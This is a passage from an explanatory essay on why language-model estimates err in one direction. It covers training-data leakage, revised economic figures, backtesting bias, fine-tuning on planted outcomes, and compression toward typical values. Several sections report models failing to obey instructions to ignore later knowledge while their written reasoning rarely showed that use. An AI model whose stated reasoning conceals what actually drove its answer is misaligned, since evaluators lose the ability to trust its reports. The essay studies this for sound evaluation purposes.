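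When the true value did not rank first after 5 appearances, the adjacent month's value usually did (in 10 of 11 cases in one run, 11 of 15 in another and 6 of 6 in a third). Kotawala concludes that the model retrieves values by date but cannot always tell nearby dates apart. That is plausible, but the adjacent month's value was the only wrong candidate from the same series, so the test could not show whether the model was just as likely to confuse March 2004 with a month in 1987.

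A task with free answers gives better evidence of confusion between nearby dates. In *The Memorization Problem*, GPT-4o read sets of front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* and guessed the date. For headlines from before the cutoff, it gave the exact day 47 per cent of the time and the right month 90 per cent of the time. Its guesses were off by 9.5 days on average, but the early and late ones nearly cancelled out, leaving an average error of less than a day in either direction. In a similar example from *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026), a model correctly recalled that Anna Sawai had won an Emmy but placed the ceremony on 22 September instead of 15 September.

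When a model retrieves the value for a neighbouring month, the size of the error depends on how much the series changes from month to month. In Kotawala's random series, neighbouring months differ by about 5 points on average, so retrieving the wrong one is no better than guessing at random. With unemployment, the same mistake would produce an error of about a tenth of a point and might pass for accurate recall. The direction of the errors also depends on the series. If a quantity rises steadily, a model that tends to retrieve the previous month's value will underestimate it almost every time. If the model retrieves the previous and following months equally often, the errors will roughly cancel out.

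### Recalled values inside another score

Recall can also affect answers to questions that don't ask for the recalled quantity. Kotawala asked Sonnet how investors had felt about American shares in each of 77 months, on a scale from −1 to +1. These sentiment scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the true market returns. Someone unaware of recall might conclude that the model was good at judging the mood of the market.

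Kotawala then fitted a straight line that predicted each sentiment score from the return Sonnet recalled for that month, and subtracted the prediction from the score. The remainder had a correlation of 0.02 with the true returns. For Opus, the correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.02.

This result does not quite show that the models recalled a return and converted it into a sentiment score. Sonnet's recalled returns were almost identical to the true ones, with a correlation of 0.98. Subtracting everything the recalled returns could predict therefore also removed nearly everything the true returns could predict, wherever the sentiment scores came from. A model that relied on memorised newspaper stories about a crash, and never used the return itself, would have produced much the same drop.

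Kotawala's test on months from 1926 to 1965 suggests that such memories do matter. Sonnet recalled the returns from that era poorly, with a correlation of 0.31. Its sentiment scores still rose with the true returns at nearly the same rate as in the later period, but they were only weakly related to the returns it recalled. Kotawala suggests that the model drew on general knowledge of events such as the Great Depression. Either way, the information came from training, because the question contained only a date. The subtraction would be more useful if the model had also read a document from the month, but only where its recalled values differed clearly from the true ones.

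### Earlier and later versions of the same figure

For some quantities, the training data contain several answers to the same question. Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of economic growth within weeks and then revise it as more data come in. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) found that each quarterly figure for American gross domestic product (GDP) went through about ten revisions on average. A newspaper archive will mostly contain the first estimate, while a later economic history will use a revised one.

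Crane and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 3.5 kept these versions apart. They asked it for each quarter's figures ten times and averaged the answers. The model was very accurate on unemployment in the 2010s, with a root mean squared error of 0.07 points. For GDP growth the error was 1.07 points, and the answers missed many of the quarter-to-quarter swings. The prompt told the model to reason step by step. Doing so made recall worse in Kotawala's test, so a direct question might have produced better figures.

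The researchers then looked for the weighted average of first and revised growth that best matched the model's answers for 1980 to 2019. When they asked for the revised figure, the weights were 0.59 for the revised figure and 0.41 for the first. When they asked for the first figure, the weights were 0.66 for the first and 0.34 for the revised. Changing the question changed the weights, but the wrong version still had a substantial share. Because the researchers averaged ten answers, the weights do not show whether the model blended the two versions in each answer or gave one version in some answers and the other in the rest.

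Blending of this kind gives errors a predictable direction. If a model gives the first figure a weight of 0.41 when it should give the revised one, then

error = (0.41 × first + 0.59 × revised) − revised = −0.41 × (revised − first)

An upward revision therefore produces an underestimate. In an invented example of four quarters, three figures were revised up by a point and one was revised down by a point.

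| Quarter | First figure | Revised figure | Answer when asked for revised | Error | Answer when asked for first | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.59 | −0.41 | 2.34 | +0.34 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.59 | −0.41 | 1.34 | +0.34 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.41 | +0.41 | 2.66 | −0.34 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.09 | −0.41 | 2.84 | +0.34 |

The mean signed error is about −0.2 when the question asks for the revised figure and +0.17 when it asks for the first. The model has stored both correct answers for every quarter, yet its estimates are biased in a direction that depends on which version the evaluator treats as the truth. Adding more quarters would not remove the bias if revisions continued to go mostly upwards.

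Blending alone does not explain the errors in the Federal Reserve study. Crane and colleagues subtract the estimate from the truth, so their signs are reversed here to make overestimates positive. The average error was then positive in every decade from the 1980s to the 2010s, for both the first and the revised figures for GDP growth. In the 2010s it was +0.32 points for the first figures and +0.24 for the revised ones. Blending would have pushed the two averages in opposite directions, so something else must have raised the model's estimates, and the study does not identify it.

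A recalled answer can come from a published series that reports a different quantity, not just from a different revision of the same series. Kotawala asked Opus for the average temperature of the contiguous United States in 30 months. For four of them, it gave numbers such as +2.1 and −1.4, which match the published deviations from the long-term average rather than the temperatures. Those four answers raised the mean absolute error from 1.14 to 9.17 degrees Fahrenheit. All four were far too low, and together they would lower the mean signed error by about 8 degrees.

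Share splits may have had a similar effect on GPT-4o's recall of share prices. When a company splits each share into several, many websites divide all its earlier prices to match. A model that recalled one of these adjusted prices would give a figure far below the price at which the share traded at the time. In *The Memorization Problem*, GPT-4o's mean signed error for month-end prices before the cutoff was +0.2 per cent for Meta but −21 per cent for Nvidia, −26 per cent for Microsoft and −35 per cent for Apple. For the last three, the mean absolute error was only slightly larger than the size of the mean signed error, so underestimates made up most of the error. This pattern fits the companies' histories, since Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia have split their shares repeatedly and Meta never has. The paper does not test this explanation and suggests another, that the training data contain less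 about older prices.

### One period mixed with the next

Crane and colleagues also checked whether the next quarter's growth affected the model's answer for the current one. They told the model not to use any later data, then compared its errors with the next quarter's surprise, which is actual growth minus what professional forecasters had expected. If the model used only data from the current quarter and earlier ones, its errors should be unrelated to that surprise.

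Crane and colleagues found no connection between the estimate for a quarter and growth in the next quarter until they controlled for growth in the current quarter and the two before it, and for forecasters' expectations. With those controls, an extra point of surprise growth in the next quarter went with an estimate 0.27 points higher for 1960 to 1989, and 0.16 points higher for 1990 to 2024 excluding 2020. They still detected no effect for 1960 to 2024 as a whole, perhaps because the extreme pandemic quarters hid it. They call the evidence preliminary. If the effect is real, estimates should be too low for the quarter just before an unexpected recession and too high for the quarter just before an unexpected recovery.

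The direction of a recall error can also depend on the instructions. Crane and colleagues asked the same model which month's figures for 13 economic indicators were the latest available on each day over 60 weeks. On 20 per cent of days, most of its answers for at least one indicator referred to figures that nobody had published yet. For construction spending, the more common error was to cite old figures, and in some answers the model described this as conservative. The researchers then told it to name the newer release whenever it was at least 51 per cent sure. Its errors on construction spending became roughly balanced. Its errors on inflation had been balanced before, but in almost all of them it now cited figures that were not yet out.

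## Does a one-sided error show that the answers were not recalled?

A leaked answer moves an estimate towards the truth, so Spiro thinks leakage cannot create a directional bias. If he is right, any leakage made a one-sided error smaller. His argument holds if the model recalls every answer equally well, but it can fail if the model recalls some answers better than others. In either case, a one-sided error does not show that the model recalled nothing.

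Spiro needed the argument because many of his questions were old enough for the answers to have been in the models' training data. In 2025, he gave three models 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, about whether events had happened by dates between 2019 and 2025. Each model received a question's title and background and gave the probability of "yes".

| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Metaculus forecasters |
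|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean signed error, all questions | +0.118 | +0.071 | +0.140 | – |
| Brier score, all 568 questions | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.182 | 0.084 |
| Brier score, 414 questions left after filtering | 0.242 | 0.212 | 0.248 | 0.100 |

The Brier score is the mean squared error of a set of probabilities, so lower is better. Answering 0.5 every time gives a score of 0.25. All three models gave probabilities that were too high on average.

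### Filtering out the suspicious questions

Spiro treated a question as probably leaked if all three models gave a probability above 0.95 to an event that happened, or below 0.05 to one that did not. He found 154 such questions, 27.1 per cent of the total, and repeated his analysis without them.

He does not report the mean signed errors for the other 414 questions, but his rule limits what they can be. GPT-4o's errors over all the questions add up to about +67 (568 × 0.118). Each forecast he removed was within 0.05 of the outcome, so together they contributed at most 7.7 in either direction. GPT-4o's mean error on the remaining questions must be between +0.14 and +0.18. The same arithmetic gives +0.08 to +0.12 for Claude and +0.17 to +0.21 for Gemini. These ranges are approximate. Two of the Brier scores in the last row are slightly lower than the rule implies, so the filter may have worked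 a little differently in practice.

The bias therefore probably grew when the suspicious questions were removed, as Spiro's argument predicts. But it would have grown whether the model had remembered those answers or simply found the questions easy, because removing questions with errors near zero raises the average error of the rest.

The filter cannot separate these two cases, because it selects questions partly by whether the models were right. Suppose three models with no leaked information all give each of 100 events a 3 per cent chance, and three of the events happen. Their errors are +0.03 on 97 questions and −0.97 on three, which average zero. The filter removes the 97 questions the models got right and keeps the three they got wrong, so unbiased models seem to underestimate by 0.97.

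The human forecasters' scores suggest that Spiro's filter removed many easy questions. These forecasters, on Metaculus, made their predictions before the outcomes, so they could not have recalled the answers. Their Brier score still got worse after the filtering, from 0.084 to 0.100, which means it was only about 0.04 on the questions he removed. The remaining 414 questions therefore make the models look worse than a fair sample of unleaked questions would. The filter also misses half-remembered answers, since a model that vaguely recalls an event might give it a probability of 0.8.

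### What half-remembering does to an error

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe partial recall with a simple equation. It starts from the honest estimate, which is the estimate the same model would give if it had no leaked information about the answer. Leakage then mixes in some of the truth:

estimate = (1 − w) × honest estimate + w × truth

The weight w is 0 if the model recalls nothing and 1 if it recalls the answer fully. Subtracting the truth from both sides gives the error:

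error = (1 − w) × honest estimate + w × truth − truth

error = (1 − w) × (honest estimate − truth)

error = (1 − w) × honest error

Partial recall makes the error smaller but never changes its sign. Zhang and Stadie wrote the equation for probabilities, but the algebra is the same for hours or ratings. In the earlier example, a model estimated 80 hours for a 100-hour job because the transcript left out two stages. Partial recall would move that estimate closer to 100 hours, but not above it.

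| Weight on the recalled answer (w) | Estimate | Error | Squared error | Fall in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | −20 | 400 | – |
| 0.25 | 85 | −15 | 225 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 90 | −10 | 100 | 75% |
| 0.75 | 95 | −5 | 25 | 94% |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Squared error falls faster than the error itself. A weight of 0.25 on the recalled answer cuts the squared error by almost half but the bias by only a quarter. Weak recall can therefore make a model look considerably more skilful without making its errors much less one-sided.

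Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, get the same result from a different starting point. They split an outcome into a part that the evidence predicts and a surprise, and assume the model recalls a fraction of the surprise. That fraction is how much the model has stored about the case multiplied by how readily it uses what it has stored. The error is the rest of the surprise. In their equation, a model that has stored every answer but never uses them makes the same errors as a model that has stored none.

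If w is the same for every item, the mean signed error is (1 − w) times the honest mean error. Leakage of this kind cannot create a bias, so Spiro is right about it, but an evaluator who finds a bias still cannot rule leakage out. Model B, in the first example of five customers, guessed 1.6 points too low on average. Its five errors would be the same whether it recalled nothing or had honest estimates of 8, 3, 4, 1 and 7, which are 3.2 points too low on average, and a partial memory of each rating moved them halfway to the truth.

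The equation also assumes that whatever the model recalls is correct. It does not cover a model that recalls an early figure for economic growth when the question is about the revised one, since that memory can make the estimate less accurate.

### When a model recalls only some of the answers

Suppose that, without having memorised any answers, a model gives estimates that are 10 too high on half of the items and 10 too low on the other half, so its mean error is zero. If it had memorised the answers to the first half only, the errors there would be zero, the others would stay at −10, and the mean error would be −5. Memorising these answers would halve the mean squared error, from 100 to 50, and create a directional bias.

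The general rule follows from averaging (1 − w) × honest error over the items:

mean error = (1 − mean w) × mean honest error − covariance of w and honest error

The covariance is the average of the products of two quantities minus the product of their averages. Here it measures whether the model best recalls the items it would otherwise overestimate. In the example it is +5, which produces the mean error of −5. If recall is uncorrelated with the errors the model would make without it, the covariance is zero and leakage only shrinks the bias.

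Selective recall can also reverse a bias. Suppose that, without recall, a model's errors are −20 on half of the items and +10 on the rest, so it underestimates by 5 on average. If it recalls the answers to only the items it would have underestimated, those errors become 0 and it overestimates by 5 on average.

Uneven recall seems to be normal. Gao and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, whether a company's share price rose or fell on a particular day. They gave it only the company and the date, and allowed "unknown" as an answer. For days between 2012 and 2023, the model put nearly all its probability on "unknown" in about 42 per cent of cases, and at least 95 per cent on "up" or "down" in about 23 per cent. For days in 2024, after its training data ended, it never put even 0.01 per cent on "up" or "down". The model's answers helped to predict returns only on the days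 when it tended to favour "up" or "down" over "unknown".

The size of the error also depends on the size of the company. *The Memorization Problem* found that GPT-4o's average error for month-end share prices in the decade before its cutoff was about 3 per cent for the largest companies and 15 per cent for the smallest.

For recall to cause a bias, it must also be related to the direction of the errors the model would make without it. News coverage could link the two. In July 2020, Kodak announced a government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and its shares rose by about 318 per cent the next day. Given only the company's name and the date, Llama assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". Any reasonable forecast from the announcement would have been far too low, so recall removes a huge underestimate. If sudden rises attract more coverage than equally large falls, recall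 will remove more underestimates than overestimates, and the remaining errors will tend to be overestimates. Gao and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

Recalling some answers can itself make a model's errors one-sided, especially on yes-or-no questions. An imperfect forecast is always too low for an event that happened and too high for one that did not. Events that happen presumably leave more text behind, so a model may be more likely to recall them. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to each of ten events and four of them happen. Its errors are −0.6 on four questions and +0.4 on six, which average zero. If it fully recalls two of the events that happened, its mean error becomes +0.12.

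That is almost exactly GPT-4o's mean error in Spiro's study. The match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen here, but the example shows that fairly modest selective recall could produce a bias that large. Spiro does not report how many of the 154 suspicious questions had the answer "yes", which would have helped to show whether recall favoured events that happened.

### A bias produced by planted answers

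Zhang and Stadie measured a directional effect of leakage by further training two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, on about 95 million tokens of text. The text included invented news reports and similar documents about forecasting questions. Both copies read the same documents, except that only one copy's versions stated how the events had turned out. Zhang and Stadie randomly assigned each of 988 questions 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents.

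The copy that read the outcomes became more accurate on those questions. With 64 documents, its Brier score was 0.063 better than the other copy's, and with no documents there was no detectable difference. The estimated weight on the recalled answer rose from 0.24 after one document to 0.42 after 64.

After 64 documents, that weight was about 0.5 on the easier questions but only 0.16 on the hardest fifth, where the model's errors without the outcomes were largest. The largest errors may therefore persist more than small ones when outcomes leak.

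The copy that read the outcomes also became less likely to answer "yes" in general. In its documents, 83 per cent of the outcomes were "no". On 543 later questions that none of the documents covered, its average probability of "yes" was 0.097 lower than the other copy's. The two copies' mean signed errors differed by the same amount, because both answered the same questions.

The model had never seen the answers to those 543 questions, so this shift did not come from recalling them. The model seems to have learned that the answer is usually "no". The shift still contradicts the general claim that leakage creates no directional bias, and it is as large as some of the biases Spiro reported. Zhang and Stadie think that training on so many similar documents probably exaggerated the shift, so leakage from ordinary web text may have a weaker effect.

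### Why more test questions would not help

Zhang and Stadie prove that the pattern of a model's errors does not reveal how much it recalled, however many questions it answers. Their theorem is about backtests, in which a model answers questions about past events as if they had not yet happened. The evaluator has the forecasts, the outcomes, the dates and perhaps human forecasts of the same events. She wants to know how much leakage improved the score, measured as the gap between the model's actual score and the score its honest estimates would have received.

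The proof assumes only that leakage never worsens the average score on questions from before the training cutoff and has no effect on questions from after it. Say the model's Brier score on the earlier questions is 0.15. Without leakage, it could have scored anything from 0.15 to 1, the worst possible score. Each of these values fits the data equally well, given a matching amount of leakage, so leakage could have improved the score by anything from 0 to 0.85. A million more questions would measure the 0.15 more precisely without narrowing that range.

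The upper end is unrealistic because a score of 1 requires complete confidence in the wrong outcome every time. If an evaluator assumes that the honest estimates would score no worse than answering 0.5 to everything, she can narrow the range to between 0 and 0.10. That range still includes zero, and it is narrower because of her assumption, not the data.

The theorem applies to signed errors as well as to scores, because it already allows the evaluator to know every forecast and every outcome.

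She could try to learn about the honest estimates from questions after the cutoff, where the model cannot have seen the answers. But models have more background knowledge about the period around their cutoff than about later months. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of their questions, by between 0.044 and 0.061 on a measure based on the Brier score. The usual comparison of older and newer questions would have flagged all four for leakage that could not have occurred. Separating leakage from background knowledge requires outside information, such as the answers of a comparable model known to be free of leakage.

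### Telling a model to forget

Another way to look for the estimate a model would make without recall is to tell it to ignore information from after a certain date. *The Memorization Problem* proves that we cannot identify this estimate from the resulting answers without further assumptions. An accurate answer could be a skilful forecast or a recalled value. An inaccurate answer could be a forecasting error, or the model could have the right value stored but give the answer it associates with someone who does not know it.

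The researchers tried this by telling GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asking it for America's quarterly economic growth rates from 2011 to 2023. They put the instruction in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), in the question itself, or in both.

| Where the instruction appeared | Answers | Refusals | Mean signed error (points) | Mean absolute error (points) |
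|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 50 | 1 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Question only | 18 | 32 | +0.60 | 0.61 |
| Both | 13 | 38 | +0.58 | 0.59 |

The instruction clearly failed when it was given only in the system prompt. GPT-4o's answers for the forbidden years were closer to the truth than its answers for 1990 to 2010, where its mean absolute error was 0.11 points.

When the instruction appeared in the question, the model mostly refused to answer, and the answers it did give were nearly all too high. This one-sided error did not mean that the answers were missing from its training data, because under the first instruction the same model stated growth in almost all of these quarters to within 0.05 points on average. Perhaps it was still doing something like forecasting from older evidence and missing a slowdown in growth, as the high answers alone would suggest. The 13 or 18 quarters it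 answered may not be typical, and so few answers cannot show how large the bias would be in general.

Newer models also have difficulty setting aside what they know when told to. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Without that instruction, the models did much better on questions that had resolved before their training cutoffs than on later ones. The instruction closed only 48 per cent of that gap.

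Some of the remaining gap could be legitimate, because someone forecasting from January 2023 would find the events of 2023 easier to predict than those of 2025. Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. Li and colleagues did this with questions that resolved in the last three months of 2024. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, had a Brier score of 0.204. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of the year, had a better score of 0.136, even though it did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions that were new to both.

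The models' written reasoning gave little sign of this. When Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning along with the instruction, more than 98 per cent of it did not mention anything after the date they had set. The instruction closed 91 per cent of the gap for business questions but only 33 per cent for politics and geopolitics. Telling a model to forget can therefore make its recall more selective, and leakage creates a bias when recall is selective.

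### What a one-sided error does rule out

A model that accurately recalled nearly every answer, and used what it recalled, could not have a large mean error. Its error on those answers would be zero, so the whole bias would have to come from the other items. For the baseball fans, GPT-4.1's mean error with the baseline prompt was −0.96 on a scale from 0 to 10. If it had recalled half of the ratings exactly, its mean error on the other half would have been −1.92, which is possible. If it had recalled 90 per cent, its mean error on the rest would have been −9.6, so it would have had to guess close to 0 for fans who almost all gave a 10. It could not have recalled and used more than about 90 per cent, because its errors on the rest would have had to average more than 10 points, the largest error the scale allows.

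Counting exact matches gives a much tighter limit. GPT-4.1 gave exactly the right rating for 36 per cent of the fans, so it cannot have correctly recalled and reported more than that share. The true share could be zero, since a model can often guess a 9 or a 10 correctly from an enthusiastic comment.

If the model partly recalled an answer, the size of its error can limit how much weight the recalled answer had. Suppose a fan gave a 10 and the model guessed 5. The model's estimate without recall could not have been below 0, so that estimate was off by at most 10, twice the actual error. The weight on the recalled answer in Zhang and Stadie's equation was therefore at most 0.5. If the model guessed 9, the weight could have been as high as 0.9. An overestimated job length sets no such limit, because the estimate without recall could have been any number of hours too high.

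## Why do estimates drift toward the middle, and how can that mislead?

Compression means that a model overestimates small quantities and underestimates large ones. Rough evidence is enough to cause this if the model allows for the roughness by moving its estimates towards a typical value. It can happen without leaked answers, or evidence that leaves out mostly good or mostly bad things. An evaluator who tested such a model only on large quantities would find nearly every estimate too low, and could easily mistake this for the effect of an omitted signal.

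Suppose the true values in a test average 50. For each item, the evidence suggests a number that may be too high or too low but is right on average. The model gives this number a weight of 0.6 and the typical value a weight of 0.4:

estimate = 0.6 × number suggested by the evidence + 0.4 × 50

For items with a true value of 90, the estimates average 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74. For items with a true value of 10, they average 26. The errors are −16 and +16. For a set of items chosen by their true values,

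mean error = 0.4 × (50 − average true value in the set)

The average error is zero over the whole test and −16 over a sample whose true values are all 90. A similar bias appears even in a representative sample if the estimates drift towards the wrong value. For example, if the true values averaged 70 and the estimates still drifted towards 50, they would be too low by 8 on average.

### Why the best possible estimator compresses too

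To minimise mean squared error, a model should give estimates closer to the middle than unreliable evidence suggests. Suppose half of a company's 100 jobs took 30 hours and half took 70. The only evidence about each job is a description that makes it sound either long or short, and the description is right 80 per cent of the time. Of the 50 jobs that sound long, 40 took 70 hours and 10 took 30, so their average is 62 hours. An estimate of 62 therefore gives the lowest mean squared error for jobs that sound long, and by the same reasoning 38 is best for jobs that sound short.

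| True length | Description sounds | Jobs | Best estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | long | 40 | 62 | −8 |
| 70 | short | 10 | 38 | −32 |
| 30 | long | 10 | 62 | +32 |
| 30 | short | 40 | 38 | +8 |

The estimate is too low by an average of 12.8 hours for the 70-hour jobs and too high by the same average for the 30-hour jobs, with every job in each group missing in the same direction. An evaluator who tested only the 70-hour jobs would see only underestimates. She might then look for work that the descriptions leave out, even though the estimator already makes the best possible use of the descriptions.

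The same holds when the true values vary continuously. If the true values and the errors in the evidence both follow bell curves, the best weight on the evidence is

variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors in the evidence)

With variances of 600 and 400, this gives the weight of 0.6 used above. Giving the evidence full weight would remove the compression but raise the mean squared error from 240 to 400. When the evidence is less precise, the best weight is lower and the compression is stronger.

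### Sorting the errors by the estimate

If we sort the jobs by their estimates instead, the errors in each group add up to zero. Of the 50 jobs estimated at 62 hours, 40 have an error of −8 hours and 10 have an error of +32 hours. The errors for the jobs estimated at 38 hours also cancel out. This always happens with the best possible estimator, because its estimate is the average true value of all the items with the same evidence.

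A plot of errors against true values therefore slopes downwards even for an ideal estimator, but a plot of errors against estimates should be flat and centred on zero. If the second plot is not, the estimator could do better with the same evidence. GPT-4.1 fails this check on the baseball surveys. Fans for whom it predicted a 6 had given 7.4 on average, a gap that ideal compression would not produce.

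The economists Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, turned this check into a regression, which fits a straight line that predicts the truth from the estimate:

truth = intercept + slope × estimate + remainder

Mincer and Zarnowitz fitted a straight line that predicts the outcome from the forecast, rather than the forecast from the outcome, because the forecast is available first. An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 mean that no straight-line correction would improve the estimates. A slope below 1 means the estimates are too spread out, so the high ones should come down and the low ones should go up, while a slope above 1 means they are too close together. When the slope is 1, the intercept is the constant amount by which the estimates are too low, or too high if it is negative. With any other slope, the intercept does not measure the bias by itself, so they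 tested the two numbers jointly first.

The table applies the regression to five estimators that use the evidence from the first example.

| Weight on the evidence | Mean error at a true 90 | Mean error at a true 10 | Intercept | Slope | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0.6 | 400 |
| 0.8 | −8 | +8 | 12.5 | 0.75 | 280 |
| 0.6 | −16 | +16 | 0 | 1 | 240 |
| 0.3 | −28 | +28 | −50 | 2 | 330 |
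| 0.6, then subtract 10 | −26 | +6 | 10 | 1 | 340 |

The last estimator behaves like one that ignores a signal worth 10 points on average. When the true value is 90, its error is −26, close to the −28 of the estimator that gives too much weight to the typical value. The regression distinguishes the two, with slopes of 1 and 2 respectively.

Regressing true values on estimates does not correct for choosing the sample by true value. If the sample contains only 70-hour jobs, the true value is 70 whatever the estimate, so the fitted line has a slope of 0 and an intercept of 70. Choosing jobs by their descriptions or estimates does not cause this problem.

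Mincer and Zarnowitz also proved that forecasts which pass their test, and make full use of the latest known value, vary less from year to year than the outcomes do. Good forecasters therefore tend to underestimate changes. The business forecasters they studied underestimated 43 of 64 increases in America's gross national product between 1953 and 1963. But in six of the nine sets of forecasts they examined in detail, the predicted changes varied more than the actual ones. They concluded that the forecasters had mainly been too cautious about growth in series that kept rising. This bias could have been mistaken for the underestimation expected of good forecasters.

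### Do language models weigh evidence like this?

People's estimates of lengths and durations also drift towards the middle of the range they have seen. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, gave nine models tasks adapted from experiments on human perception. The models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two lines' lengths, the distance between the ends of a winding path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. Each question came with the earlier questions and the model's answers to them. When Meta's Llama-4 Maverick estimated line ratios, its answers drifted towards the middle much as people's do.

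A model that always shifted its estimates towards some fixed number would show the same drift, so Ma and colleagues also blurred the images, told the models that the data were noisy, or lengthened the record of earlier questions. A model that weighs evidence by its quality should then rely more on the typical value, and the more accurate models generally did.

The researchers could also change the value the models leaned towards. When they gave a deliberately misleading range for the earlier values, the models' errors generally grew. Putting a few example answers in a prompt may therefore change the direction of the errors without changing the evidence about any item.

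### Fermi questions

Fortuna and Bertalanič made the largest measurement of compression, using 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 Fermi questions. For each model, they fitted a line to the median error on each question, in orders of magnitude, against the logarithm of the true answer. They left out 43 questions with extremely large or small answers. All 15 slopes were negative, from −0.21 to −0.48, so when the true answer was ten times larger, the estimates were typically only three to six times larger.

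The median model's line crossed zero at about two million. Every model overestimated quantities below a million on average, and every model underestimated quantities above a billion. The choice of questions could therefore reverse the apparent bias. In a separate set of 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, the true answers ranged from 13 to 382, and all 14 models tested overestimated. Someone who saw only those questions might try to explain why language models overcount objects. Fortuna and Bertalanič draw no conclusion from such a small set on its own.

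These slopes come from sorting by the true answer, so they do not show that the models leaned too far towards the middle. Fortuna and Bertalanič also fitted the regression of truth on estimate, and its slope was below one. Their figures for the individual models imply least-squares slopes of roughly 0.27 to 0.60, so an estimate ten times higher went with a true answer only about two to four times higher. The models did compress their estimates, but too little for the information they had, as with the weight of 0.8 in the table above.

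Better information should reduce compression, and the 500 Science Olympiad questions that the models also answered show some sign of this. The slope was −0.06 for the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b, and −0.44 for the least accurate, Qwen2.5-3B. The relationship is loose, though, since Mistral-7B was nearly as inaccurate as Qwen2.5-3B but had a slope of only −0.12.

Compression explains a fairly small part of the errors. The straight-line trend accounted for a median of 17 per cent of the variation in error between questions. After the researchers removed the trend, the average errors of two models on the same questions still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69, so when one model overestimated a quantity by more than the trend predicted, the others usually did too.

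Fortuna and Bertalanič caution that these shared errors do not show what caused them, and neither do the recurring errors of a single model. They checked one possible cause, mistakes in the answer key, by looking for questions on which the models agreed but were far from the official answer. Removing the 29 they found changed the typical size of the shared error by only about 5 per cent, so mistakes in the key are probably not the main source.

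### Why asking again does not help

If each answer were equally likely to be too high or too low, averaging thirty answers from one model would reduce its error by 74 to 79 per cent, instead of the 1.7 per cent mentioned earlier.

Discussion did not help much either. Fortuna and Bertalanič let five copies of each of 15 models read one another's answers and revise their own twice. The spread of the answers fell by 93 per cent, but the variation in average error between questions changed by a median of less than 1 per cent. For 12 of the models, at least three of the five copies gave the same final number on at least half of the questions. An evaluator could mistake that agreement for accuracy.

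Combining different models worked slightly better than using single-model teams. A team of five models with similar accuracy had 6.6 per cent less error than the average for those models' single-model teams, but it did not beat the best of those teams.

These models were fairly small, with at most 73 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the researchers turned off extended reasoning. Larger models that reason at length may behave differently. The prompt also affected the size of the bias. The researchers tested six models with both an older prompt and a newer one that told them to break the quantity into factors. The models' average overestimate fell from 0.88 orders of magnitude with the older prompt to 0.55 with the newer one.

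### Short and long software jobs

Anthropic found compression in a more practical setting when it compared Claude's estimates with the time developers had recorded on 1,000 software tickets. The table shows two correlations with the recorded times, one of which, the rank correlation, depends only on the order of the jobs from shortest to longest.

| Source of the estimates | Rank correlation | Correlation of the logarithms |
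|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, given ten jobs with their true lengths | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Claude overestimated short jobs and underestimated long ones, and its estimates were much more compressed than the developers'. It also tended to overestimate overall.

The correlations indicate how much compression to expect. The slope of truth on estimate times the slope of estimate on truth equals the squared correlation. For an ideal estimator, the slope of truth on estimate is 1, so the slope of estimate on truth equals the squared correlation. With Claude's correlation of 0.46, that slope is 0.21, so a job ten times longer would get an estimate only about 1.6 times longer. With the developers' correlation of 0.67, the estimate would be about 2.8 times longer. An estimator with as little information as Claude should therefore compress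 its estimates heavily, and more than the developers should.

Compression and missing context are therefore compatible explanations. Claude had less context than the developers, which presumably lowered its correlation, and a lower correlation makes stronger compression appropriate. To tell whether Claude compressed too much, an evaluator would need to regress the true values on Claude's estimates, because the correlations are not enough to determine this.

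The overall direction of the errors is more informative about omissions that push estimates one way. If tickets rarely mention the snags that make jobs run long, and Claude did not allow for this, its estimates should be too low on average, but they were more often too high. The underestimates for long jobs are weak evidence of such an omission, because long jobs are more likely than others to have hit a snag.

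Mistakes in the recorded times could also exaggerate the compression. If a developer forgets to stop the clock, the job looks long and a sensible estimate looks too low. Grouping jobs by estimate reduces this problem because recording mistakes in both directions can cancel out within each group.

The ten example jobs gave Claude a better idea of typical lengths but no more context about the ticket being estimated, so the correlations unsurprisingly barely moved. The examples may still have reduced Claude's general tendency to overestimate, but a correlation can't show this because it stays the same if every estimate falls by the same percentage.

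Because Claude's estimates are compressed, Anthropic infers that the real differences in task length between occupations may be larger than the estimates suggest. Claude put the average management task at 2.0 hours and food preparation tasks at roughly 20 to 30 minutes. But the subject of a conversation usually gives some idea of the occupation, and an ideal estimator is right on average for any group it can recognise from the evidence. Claude would understate the gap between occupations if it moved its estimates too far towards a typical length, and compression across individual tickets does not establish that it did.

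### Other estimates of time

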